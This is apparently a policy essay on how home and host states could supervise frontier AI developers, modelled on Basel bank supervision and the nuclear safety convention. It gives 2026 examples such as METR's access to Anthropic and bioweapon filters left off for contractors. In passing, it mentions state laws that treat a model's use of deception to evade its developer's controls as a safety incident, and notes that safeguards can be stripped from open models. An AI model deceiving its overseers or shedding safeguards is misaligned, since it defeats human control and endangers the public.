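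Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Because of examples that the company had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. A foreign government that relied on the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring. But the reviewers also had only the company's own account, so they could test its reasoning but not independently check its facts. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions.

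Anthropic has since gone further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Syzov (2026) reports in a Ukrainian article that the team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The company gave up its veto but can require redactions in categories that the two sides defined in advance.

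Redactions can still remove important evidence. In November METR used extensive non-public data to assess how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR agreed in a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Other governments would want to know that and to see METR's reasons.

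Some facts are much easier to establish. Anthropic disclosed in August that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had been off for eleven months in conversations with contractors. This affected 133 million exchanges, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). An inspector could probably have found the problem by listing every route into the models and testing the filter on each, without needing a theory of misalignment.

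A home authority could therefore confirm whether safeguards are running, who has access to the weights, and whether the company carried out the tests it describes. It could not yet confirm that a powerful model is safe, because even evaluators with good access lack methods to establish this. Bank supervisors also misjudge whether a bank is sound, but they have far more experience of failed banks than anyone has of dangerous AI systems.

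METR's researchers are at Anthropic by invitation and have no authority to make the company change anything. A government inspector would need a legal right to enter, see everything and order the company to fix problems. The inspector could then read the material that Anthropic withholds from the public, but state B would still have to take state A's word for what it contained.

The other two powers that a home authority needs under the 1992 standards are easier to apply to AI developers. A could forbid a developer from training models through an affiliate that A's inspectors cannot visit, or from keeping copies of its weights in a country that would not guard them. Neither rule requires better methods of evaluating models. Bingham's lesson about opaque structures applies almost unchanged.

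### Permission to go abroad

A bank needs its home authority's agreement before it expands into another country. China is considering a rule of similar form for AI. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026).

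The draft shows that a home state can claim the power to decide where its developers' models go. The Biden administration also tried this in January 2025, when it issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May that it was rescinding the rule.

But export control and outward consent serve different purposes. An export licence mainly protects the interests of the country that issues it, such as its security or its lead in a technology. China's commerce ministry did name preventing misuse as one of its aims, but a bank supervisor giving outward consent is also supposed to make sure that the host can supervise the new office and that information will flow back. If China approved exporting a model to state B without checking whether anyone in B could oversee its use, the decision would satisfy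 export law but fall short of the Basel standard.

The draft also leaves out access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, which is how most people abroad use a frontier model. The omission is understandable, because requiring two governments to consent to every new model in every country would be unworkable. A bank opens a foreign branch on a particular date and needs premises and a licence, whereas a developer can start serving customers in another country without sending anyone there.

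An older suggestion from the Basel Committee might suit online services better. In 1983 only about half of its member countries had procedures for authorising their banks' expansion abroad. The Committee proposed that the others at least require a bank to notify its home authority before it set up in a foreign country. A could similarly require developers to report where they plan to offer a new model, and send those countries the information and a summary of its own review. B could object or ask questions. A and B would reserve formal consent for bigger steps, such as putting a copy of the weights in a data centre in B.

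### Inspectors and other people's secrets

Home authorities would sometimes need information from other countries to supervise a developer properly. If the home state, A, suspected that people in state B were using the developer's model to develop a weapon, A's inspectors might want to read those users' conversations. B's government would have good reason to worry about who else in A might read them.

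Bank supervisors had much the same argument about depositors' names. The Basel Committee and the Offshore Group of Banking Supervisors concluded that home authorities did not routinely need to know who a bank's depositors were, and that totals were usually enough. Home authorities should have access to names in exceptional cases, such as suspected serious crime. They should request names for a specific supervisory purpose and not pass them to third parties without the host's consent. The host could stop an inspection if it believed the inspection had some other purpose.

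The working group also described ways to inspect an office without giving a foreign official access to everything. The host's staff could carry out the inspection under the home authority's direction, or an outside auditor could follow the home authority's instructions and report to both authorities. For AI, B's officials could search the records of local users and tell A only what was relevant to its investigation.

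These arrangements depend on trust that the home authority will keep its promises, which it sometimes cannot do. The working group acknowledged that courts in many countries could order a supervisor to reveal confidential information. The fear of disclosure would be greater with AI because conversations can reveal far more than a bank balance, and because many governments suspect that other countries' intelligence agencies have access to the technology companies based there. In practice, A might get such information from few states other than its close allies.

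### Refusing a subsidiary, a website or a download

If B decides that A does not supervise its developers adequately, what B can do depends on how the models reach its territory.

A host state has the most control over a foreign AI developer that has a subsidiary there. It could withhold a licence, exclude the subsidiary from public contracts, or require it to accept local inspectors and a local manager with the power to switch off the service. Host states can impose similar conditions on foreign banks. For AI, the state would usually have to pass a law first, since few countries require a licence to sell it, but the state could then give orders directly to the subsidiary.

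A developer that serves B over the internet is harder to exclude, though not impossible. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, though determined users could disguise their location, and restored it about four weeks later after adding privacy information and age checks. The order was unrelated to American supervision of OpenAI, but it showed that a medium-sized country can get a large developer to change its service by restricting access.

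The same authority had less success with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. DeepSeek told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. The authority ordered a block in January 2025, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But Italians could still download the weights of DeepSeek's models because the company had published them for anyone to use.

Downloadable weights are the hardest case. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) reported on the use of downloadable Chinese models by three American companies, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American infrastructure, and one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb and DoorDash had neither paid a Chinese developer nor kept a commercial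 agreement with one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The United States could therefore expel every Chinese AI company without affecting these uses.

The committees' Republican chairmen compare Chinese AI models to the equipment American telephone companies bought from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The chairmen argue that AI models may be harder to remove, because people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

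These measures would restrict the users of a model instead of its developer. They would probably work on Airbnb, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but they would not work on criminals. The committees cite public reports that an attacker who broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korea could not have stopped that attacker by refusing DeepSeek a licence. The committees also warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from one capable Chinese model with a few thousand dollars of computing.

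The chairmen want Americans to use American models, so they have reason to emphasise the dangers of Chinese ones. Their complaint is also nearly the opposite of the one against BCCI, which supervisors should have refused because no home government had enough control over it. The chairmen object that Beijing has too much control over Chinese developers. If states used host refusal in both cases, a home state could improve its supervision and still find its companies shut out, so it would have less reason to try. An AI version of the rule would need to separate objections to poor supervision from objections to a rival government.

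States can effectively refuse the release of a model with downloadable weights only before publication, and only the home state is in a position to do so. Outward consent therefore matters more for these models than for any other kind. Yet China's draft controls are weakest on this point, because they exempt technology already made public through open-source releases and offer simplified licensing for open-source exports. There is a case for leniency, since free models help poorer countries and researchers who could not otherwise afford them, but neither A nor B can recall a dangerous model once it is published.

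### Who can afford to refuse?

Suppose B is a small country whose hospitals, schools and software companies all rely on a model from A. If B bars the developer, the developer loses a small part of its sales, but B may lose a tool that its neighbours still have. B could admit the model and supervise it alone, as the Basel standards allow, but it probably has nobody who can evaluate a frontier model. Countries like B therefore need good supervision in A more than other countries do, but are less able to insist on it.

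This objection is strong when B acts alone and tries to ban a model altogether. But B could instead keep the model out of the power grid and hospitals' critical systems until A improves its supervision, and leave everyone else free to use it. This would be much less burdensome than a ban and would still reduce the harm from a malfunction.

A large market has more choices. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model or have it withdrawn from the market, wherever its developer is based. The Commission examines the developer directly, so it does not have to rely on American supervision. This is close to the option of admitting a foreign bank and supervising it locally. But strict rules can lead developers to withhold models even from a market as large as the EU. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from Europe and blamed unpredictable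 regulation.

Smaller countries could get some of the same power by acting together. Bank supervisors did this through the 1992 standards, and every authority that followed the standards made the same demand of a bank with inadequate supervision at home. A coalition of AI host states could share a team of evaluators and agree on the questions to put to home authorities. Its members would be tempted to make separate deals with the home state, which might encourage this. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. A coalition would have to include at least one large market to withstand that kind of pressure.

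The coalition would also have to decide how to treat the United States, which would fail the Basel test today because its federal reviews are still voluntary. California's statute requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but does not provide for inspections. A coalition is unlikely to bar almost all the leading models at once, so the allowance for authorities that are "actively working" towards the standard matters more for AI than it did for banks. Host states could admit American models for now, specify the powers they expect a federal supervisor to have, and set a date after which they would start to exclude the models from sensitive uses.

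Host refusal is worth adopting on those terms for models that companies sell through subsidiaries or over the internet. Hosts should base refusal on what they can check, as Heimann did: whether a public authority has the right to inspect the developer, has used that right, and answers other governments' questions. They should not wait for a reliable measure of model safety. For models that anyone can download, host refusal offers little protection, so other states depend on what the home state does before release.

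## What nuclear states promise about their own regulators

The 1992 bank standards set out the powers a home authority needs but leave open who funds it and whether it works for a ministry that wants the banks to grow. Governments were more specific about nuclear regulators when they adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety two years later.

### The operator's job and the state's

The state's responsibility under the preamble and the licence holder's "prime responsibility" under Article 9 are compatible because the operator and the state make different decisions. An operator decides when to replace a worn pump, how many engineers to put on the night shift and whether an odd reading justifies a shutdown. No ministry could decide these things as quickly or as well. The state decides who may run a reactor, on what conditions, and what happens to an operator who ignores them. If a pump fails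 because the operator skipped its maintenance, the operator is to blame, but the state has also failed if its inspectors knew about the skipped maintenance and did nothing.

Under Article 9, a state "shall ensure" that prime responsibility rests with the licence holder, which it can do by passing a law. It only has to take "appropriate steps" to ensure that the holder meets that responsibility, because no government can fully control what the holder does. The convention also sets strict duties for most of the institutions a state must set up, and looser ones for what happens inside the plants.

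Outsiders can easily find out whether a country has a nuclear regulator, but they may disagree about whether a particular step was appropriate. The treaty text published by the IAEA does little to settle such disagreements. Its preamble commits members to fundamental safety principles rather than detailed standards, and no article sets the thickness of a containment wall or the number of inspectors per reactor.

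### Rules, a regulator and a way to shut a plant down

Article 7 requires each state to have national safety requirements and a licensing system, and to ban running a plant without a licence. The state must also inspect plants to check whether operators follow the rules, and enforce the rules when they don't, if necessary by suspending or revoking a licence.

Article 8 of the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each state to have a regulator with "adequate authority, competence and financial and human resources". The state must also take appropriate steps to separate the regulator's functions effectively from those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and licensed nuclear power, and critics complained that it was too lenient with an industry it was trying to build up. Congress abolished the commission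 in 1974 and gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Japan kept its regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the Fukushima accident of 2011.

Article 14 requires thorough safety assessments, usually by the operator, before a plant is built, before it starts up and throughout its life. The assessments must take account of new operating experience, and the regulator must have them reviewed. Tests and inspections must also confirm that the plant still matches its design.

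Article 6 covers plants that were already running when a state joined, such as the older Soviet-designed reactors in eastern Europe. The state must have them reviewed as soon as possible and, where necessary, see that the operator urgently makes all reasonably practicable improvements. If that isn't enough, the plant should close as soon as practically possible, but the state may consider its energy needs and the social and economic effects, which leaves plenty of room for delay. Lithuania got most of its electricity from two Chernobyl-type reactors at Ignalina. It didn't close the second until the end of 2009, and it did so because the European Union had made closure a condition of membership.

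### How the home states of AI developers compare

These articles make a usable checklist if we replace the nuclear operator with a frontier developer. The table applies this checklist to the main home states as of early December 2026.

| | Licence | Regulator | Inspection | Power to stop a model | Separation from promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States (federal)** | No | None. Several agencies share the work | Only with the company's consent | Used in June 2026, without a statute written for the purpose | No |
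| **California and New York** | No | Existing state agencies, with a new office in New York | Mainly reports from the companies | No, only fines | Largely |
| **China** | Registration before many public services can launch | Cyberspace Administration, with several ministries | Yes, for public services | Yes, for public services | Partial. Ministries that promote the industry share the work |
| **European Union** | No, but developers must notify the Commission of the most capable models | AI Office of the European Commission | Yes, including tests of the model | Yes, within the EU market | No. The same department funds AI development |
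| **United Kingdom** | No | None. The AI Security Institute tests models | Only with the company's consent | No specific power | No. The institute belongs to a ministry that promotes AI |

The American position is the hardest to determine because official policy and the government's behaviour have diverged. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the Trump administration set out to remove obstacles to AI innovation, including regulation, while state legislatures went on passing AI laws. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that told agencies to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which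 models are powerful enough to qualify, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Under the order, none of this may be read as authority for a compulsory licence.

Within two weeks the Commerce Department had effectively banned Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). Anthropic took two new models offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore one of them for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. The same day, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration would get its newest model.

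So the US government can stop a model when it wants to. But it has no law from which developers could learn in advance what they have to show, and other governments could learn on what grounds officials decide. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it in September. Foreign governments therefore could not read the procedure the United States uses to review new models.

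By December 31, each company that signed the September accord is supposed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. But Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, so an auditor who finds too many problems may worry about losing the next contract.

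California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a little more than published frameworks and incident reports. Large developers must also send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, the successor to the department where John Heimann stopped the BCCI application. Neither law lets officials halt a model. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the privacy think tank FPF, points out that both laws treat a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls as a possible safety incident.

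### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to Article 7, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the loosest and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican and two Democratic sponsors, would have government evaluators work inside the companies and test models before internal use or release.

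Hashim and colleagues think SAFE is the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. The next few generations of models could come out within those 18 months, so the emergency power might be the only protection against them.

How well an emergency power works also depends on who has the burden of proof. The July version of FRONTIER, summarised in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), backed emergency orders with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. A developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary had to justify the order. In nuclear licensing, the operator has to show that the plant is safe before it can run. This difference may decide most of the hard cases in AI, because whoever has the burden of proof will often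 lose. METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that nobody can yet show with much confidence that a very capable model is safe, and showing that it is dangerous before it has hurt anyone may be just as difficult.

The July text would have put that burden on the government in an emergency, when it has the least time to gather evidence. A fairer rule might require the government to show only that something, such as a failed safeguard or an unexplained incident, raises a serious question, which the developer must then answer. Developers would object that officials can always find a question. That objection is a reason to allow a quick appeal to a court, as the July text did.

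### China, the European Union and Britain

China comes closest to requiring a licence. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials can inspect the service, ask about its training data and order the company to suspend it. But the rules grew out of internet censorship, and much of the assessment concerns what a chatbot will say about politics. A foreign government worried about pathogens or cyberattacks would learn little from a model passing. The rules also do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China.

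The European Union has the most complete set of powers, although few frontier developers are based there. Mistral, in France, is its best-known AI company. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the South Korean rules. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate the model, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines. An EU regulator could therefore answer most of the questions state B might want to ask, but mainly about companies based in other countries.

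Britain's position is roughly the reverse. Its AI Security Institute has tested many leading models and employs people with the expertise to challenge a developer's researchers, but companies can decline to work with it. In July 2024 the government promised binding requirements for the most powerful models, but it had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. Google DeepMind has an American parent company but its head office is in London, so some of the people who make decisions about frontier models are within British jurisdiction. The government has no specific power to direct those decisions.

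### Regulators who are also salesmen

Almost every home state would fail Article 8's requirement to separate regulation from promotion. In the United States, the Super Intelligence Force coordinates federal AI policy. Its remit includes safety, innovation and American leadership in AI (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026). At the launch of the September accord, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

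The bills in Congress would not fix this by themselves. The Commerce Department exists partly to help American companies sell their products abroad, including AI. Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary would decide whether to block a model, and might at the same time be persuading a foreign government to buy it.

Article 8 does not require a separate ministry. An AI regulator inside the Commerce Department could meet it if the regulator had its own budget, its head had a fixed term, and the Secretary could not overrule a decision to stop a model. A respectable argument against this much independence is that elected politicians should make decisions with large consequences for the economy and national security, and that an independent agency that blocked the country's best model would be hard to hold to account. But politicians could still overrule the regulator openly by changing the law. Other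 states would know if that happened, but they could not tell if a regulator was never going to stop a model in the first place.

### Examiners who stay

Most government review of AI models now happens around their release. Article 14 sets a higher standard, and American nuclear regulators meet it partly by stationing inspectors at the plants, as they have done since the late 1970s. Similarly, in 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned a team of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American bank groups.

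The case for doing this with AI developers is strong. A model and its safeguards can change after release, and a developer may use a new model internally for months before anyone outside sees it. An examiner who came only for launches could easily have missed the eleven months when Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for its contractors. A developer can also prepare more easily for scheduled tests than for an examiner who can ask for anything on any day. There are few companies to cover, so even large teams would cost little compared with what the developers spend. The government could also charge the developers for them.

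Not all the examiners need to be based at the company, because much of the evidence is electronic. British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices. The examiners should go on site for the most sensitive work, such as examining a model's weights, because each extra copy of the weights could be stolen. Schiff, the sponsor of MONITOR, has called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he has heard (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

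Placing examiners in a bank does not guarantee that they will act. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them.

Resident examiners are also more likely to be captured, meaning that they start to serve the company's interests instead of the public's. They eat lunch with its staff, hear its side of every argument first and may hope to work there one day. Because they promise to keep what they see confidential, outsiders have trouble telling whether they have been captured. Regulators limit the risk by rotating examiners. A resident inspector at an American nuclear plant can normally stay no more than seven years. A regulator can also have one team examine the same question at several companies, which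 reveals when an examiner's standards have slipped.

These remedies would be harder to use in AI. Bank regulators can temporarily bar departing examiners from joining a bank they examined, and the examiners can still work at another one. A similar ban covering every frontier developer would shut AI examiners out of most of the best jobs in the field, so fewer good people would apply for the job. Without such a ban, a developer could offer an examiner several times a government salary.

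Companies can also influence a regulator before it exists. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Companies are entitled to lobby, and they know things about their models that lawmakers don't. But a home state shouldn't let the industry write the rules if even a developer that built its reputation on safety proposes weak ones.

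### Can a government judge a frontier developer?

The more basic objection is that governments lack qualified staff. Someone who can find flaws in a developer's safety argument could probably earn far more working for the developer, and a regulator without such people might approve whatever developers submitted. If other countries relied on its approval, that would be worse than having no regulator.

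Britain's institute shows that a government can hire good researchers if it pays reasonably well and gives them interesting work. It may not show that a government can hire them as regulators, since the institute does research and has no enforcement duties. Smaller home states would struggle more. If a developer moved its managers to state D, D might have to borrow a team from another country for years.

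Following nuclear practice would make an AI regulator's job somewhat easier, because Article 14 does not require the regulator to produce the safety assessment. The developer would write it, and the regulator would look for gaps and order more tests where the argument was weak. Much of the regulator's other work, such as checking access logs or confirming that a company ran the tests it described, needs competent engineers and auditors more than leading AI researchers.

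MONITOR and FRONTIER would go further and rely on independent verification organisations for the testing. This widens the pool of testers, since a researcher who would never join the civil service might join a nonprofit like METR. But the regulator should choose the organisation and bill the developer. Outside testers also need a regulator willing to use their findings, and BCCI's auditor did not have one in the Bank of England.

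None of this closes the gap completely. For now, a government would depend heavily on the developer's own researchers to judge whether a new model would pursue aims of its own. It could set stricter conditions where the evidence was weak, such as limits on how long a model may work unsupervised.

### What a civil-only rule would leave out

The convention covers only civil power plants on land, so it leaves out research reactors and military reactors, including those on submarines. It would not have applied to two of the worst nuclear accidents before Chernobyl. Both happened in 1957 at sites that made plutonium for bombs, one at Windscale in England and the other near Kyshtym in the Urals.

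Governments would certainly demand a military exclusion for AI, and the European AI Act already has one. The line would be harder to draw than in nuclear safety, where a submarine's reactor and a power station are different machines. An army may use the same AI model as a travel agency, perhaps with a few safeguards removed. If the exclusion covered every model with a military customer, a government could remove a developer's best model from supervision by signing a contract for it. A narrower rule could exempt what the armed forces do with a model but keep the regulator in charge of how the company trains, tests and secures it. Home states would still refuse to share some of their regulators' findings with other governments.

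The nuclear convention loses relatively little by leaving out research reactors, because most are far smaller than power reactors. Excluding internal use of AI would do more harm, because unreleased models are often the most capable. The European act largely leaves out research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the American executive order is built around release dates. But California's risk summaries cover internal use, and so would the government tests under SAFE.

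Home states should make the promises in Articles 7 and 8. The most urgent is to have a regulator that can enter a developer's offices, see everything and stop a model. Another government can check much of this from abroad by reading the statute and asking how many inspectors the regulator has and what they have ordered. A licence would also help, but it should cover the developer, with a safety assessment for each major model, because companies change their models too often for officials to approve every version. For the rest, "appropriate steps" is a sensible standard while nobody can write detailed ones. The United States could not honestly make these promises today. It could come close if Congress passed SAFE with an earlier start date and gave the decision to block a model to someone other than the Commerce Secretary.

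## National reports and peer review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, each member writes a national report on its own performance, and the other members question it. Members rely on this peer review to find out whether a government has given its nuclear regulator the money and independence it promised, because the Convention gives nobody the right to send inspectors.

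### One review cycle

A review cycle normally takes three years. Nineteen months before the review meeting, members elect officers and divide into country groups. Under the IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023), the states with the most reactors go into different groups, and members draw lots to place the other states with reactors. States without reactors join in alphabetical order. Officers may not serve in the group that reviews their own country.

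Each state submits its national report seven and a half months before the meeting. The guidelines ask states to concentrate on remaining problems and on what they have done since the last meeting. The companies that run the plants should help write the report. Any member then has three and a half months to read the reports and post written questions on a restricted website. The answers are due a month before the meeting.

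Before the meeting, an officer called a rapporteur drafts a country review report on each state in the group. At the meeting, a delegation led by the state's regulator presents the national report and takes more questions. The group then agrees on the final country review report by consensus. The state under review belongs to the group, so it has a say in the wording of its own assessment.

The group sorts its findings into four categories. A "challenge" is a difficult issue for the state or a weakness it has to fix, and a "suggestion" is an action it needs to take to carry out the convention better. An "area of good performance" is something the state does well, even if others do it too. A "good practice" is a measure that has worked in at least one country, suits others with similar programmes and is not yet common.

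Finally, all the members adopt a summary report by consensus and publish it. Under the guidelines, the summary should point out significant concerns without naming the states involved, so a reader might learn that some regulators are short of staff but not which ones.

### Confidentiality and disagreements

Article 27 lets states withhold information that their own law protects, including trade secrets and information about national security. If a state shares protected information, other states may use it only for the purpose for which they received it. The debates about national reports are confidential.

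The reports are easier to get, because the IAEA publishes them within 90 days of the meeting unless the state concerned objects. The public can therefore usually read a government's report on itself but not other governments' conclusions about it.

Most regulators seem to prefer confidential peer review. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2010), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, surveyed the convention's members, and about two-thirds of those that answered thought the public should not observe review meetings. Some told the auditors that confidentiality had made their national reports more comprehensive. But secrecy also protects a government that has been warned of a weakness and done nothing, because its voters never hear of the warning.

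When members disagree about what the convention requires, Article 29 provides only for consultation. A state can object that its neighbour's regulator is a sham, but if the neighbour denies it, the article provides no court, arbitrator or vote to settle the dispute.

### The meeting of April 2026

The tenth review meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety took place in Vienna from April 13 to 24, 2026. By then the convention had 98 parties, up from 91 in March 2023. The convention's *Summary Report* (2026) describes in detail who took part.

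| | Number of parties |
|---|---|
| Bound by the convention | 98 |
| Attended the meeting | 87 |
| Attended but gave no presentation | 8 |
| Submitted no national report | 13 |
| Submitted a report late | 11 |
| Asked no written questions | 33 |

None of the 13 states without a report has a nuclear power plant, so their failure to report matters less than some other lapses. China, which has one of the world's largest nuclear programmes, was late with its report. Bangladesh, which is building its first plant, did not answer the questions it received. Iran, which has run a reactor at Bushehr since 2011, has never joined the Convention.

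The members that did ask questions asked 5,481, or about 84 each. They received 5,246 answers on time and 156 late, and 79 questions went unanswered. The country groups identified 22 good practices, 207 areas of good performance, 164 challenges and 57 suggestions.

These figures measure participation, not safety. A rise in the number of challenges could mean that plants had become more dangerous or reviewers more thorough. Members also observed that the groups had used different evaluation methods, despite new checklists meant to make them consistent. The counts are therefore unreliable even for comparing groups of countries.

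The World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body, publishes better measures in 11 areas, including unplanned automatic shutdowns. The convention does not require states to include such figures in their reports, and half of the members that answered GAO's survey said the lack of them limited the convention's usefulness.

### What members told the auditors

GAO sent its questionnaire to all 64 parties for which the convention was then in force. Only 32 completed it, but they operated 404 of the world's 437 reactors. GAO also compared the parties that responded with those that did not by region, length of membership and type of reactor, and found the two groups well balanced. It interviewed representatives of 17 parties, eight of which had not completed the questionnaire.

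Nearly all respondents called the convention very or somewhat useful for safety, at home and worldwide. They most often credited the duties to have a strong, independent regulator and to write a national report. Representatives of China and Pakistan said the convention had helped persuade their countries to make their regulators more independent. American officials said that knowing other countries would read the report made regulators and operators reconsider even routine procedures. After questions about its 2008 report, the United States agreed to discuss stricter radiation limits with state governments and plant operators.

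Many members, including some with well-established nuclear programmes, struggled to take part fully. Almost half the respondents said a lack of resources had limited their ability to write a report. More than three-quarters could not send people to every country group, because the groups meet at the same time.

This is decent evidence that writing and defending a report makes officials examine their own work, but much weaker evidence that reactors became safer. GAO asked for the opinions of participating governments, which have reason to think well of the process, and it had no safety figures to check their answers against. The convention had achieved little at the most dangerous reactors, which GAO also examined. EU membership conditions had shut eight old Soviet-designed reactors, including those at Ignalina, while Russia, which faced no such condition, was still running 11 Chernobyl-type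 reactors.

Japan must have been among the countries that completed the survey, because it had 54 reactors at the time and the parties that did not respond had at most 33 between them. GAO published the results in the spring of 2010, less than a year before the accident at Fukushima.

### Japan before Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami 14 to 15 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Its owner, TEPCO, had prepared for waves of up to 5.7 metres. The water disabled all but one of the emergency diesel generators, and three reactors lost their cooling and melted down.

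Japan had taken part in the convention's reviews for years, and had said in its national reports that the powers of its regulator, NISA, guaranteed the regulator's independence. It had also invited foreign experts to examine NISA, and in June 2007 the IAEA sent ten from nine countries, most of them senior regulators, on a six-day mission to compare Japanese regulation with the agency's safety standards. Such missions are voluntary and separate from the convention, though states often describe them in their national reports.

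The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes NISA as "effectively independent", although it was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and suggests only that the law could make its independence clearer.

The reviewers also noticed that Japan had no legal rules for accidents more severe than those its plants were designed to withstand. Japanese officials considered the plants safe enough without such rules, and operators took precautions voluntarily. The team suggested that NISA "continue to develop" its approach to such accidents. Japanese operators and regulators had also rarely acted on accidents at foreign plants. The team was firmer about this, formally recommending that NISA use inspections and enforcement to make operators learn from them.

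The Japanese parliament's inquiry into the accident called NISA's independence "a mockery" and found that the industry had captured the regulator, according to *Revisiting the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (Čavoški, 2013). The 2007 mission, by contrast, had accepted that NISA was independent in practice, though it asked Japan to clarify how NISA shared its work with another safety body. Čavoški therefore gives the reviewers too much credit when she writes that they had raised concerns about NISA's independence, which Japan then ignored.

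Outside reviewers came close to identifying one of the most important weaknesses at Fukushima, but they raised it only as the mildest kind of criticism. The format encouraged this. The government had invited the team, the visit lasted less than a week, and the IAEA describes such a mission as "neither an inspection nor an audit". Japan might also have ignored a harsher report, and nobody knows how many accidents polite advice has prevented elsewhere. But the case makes it hard to argue that reporting and review are enough on their own. Čavoški concludes that the convention's monitoring was ineffective and calls for review by independent experts.

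### The Swiss amendment

At a special meeting in August 2012, Switzerland tried to strengthen the treaty by proposing changes to five articles, Čavoški reports. One change would have required outside experts to review every national regulator periodically against the IAEA's requirements. This would have made missions like the one Japan had invited compulsory, but would not by itself have made the reviewers any tougher.

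The Swiss later concentrated on Article 18, which covers plant design. Their amendment would have required builders of new plants to aim to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to limit any release that could contaminate the surroundings for years. States would have applied the same aim to improvements at existing plants. In 2014 the members sent the proposal to a diplomatic conference, the treaty's procedure for amendments that lack consensus.

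The United States opposed the amendment, arguing that ratification would take years and leave members bound by different versions of the treaty. Countries with many older reactors also had to think about the cost of improving them.

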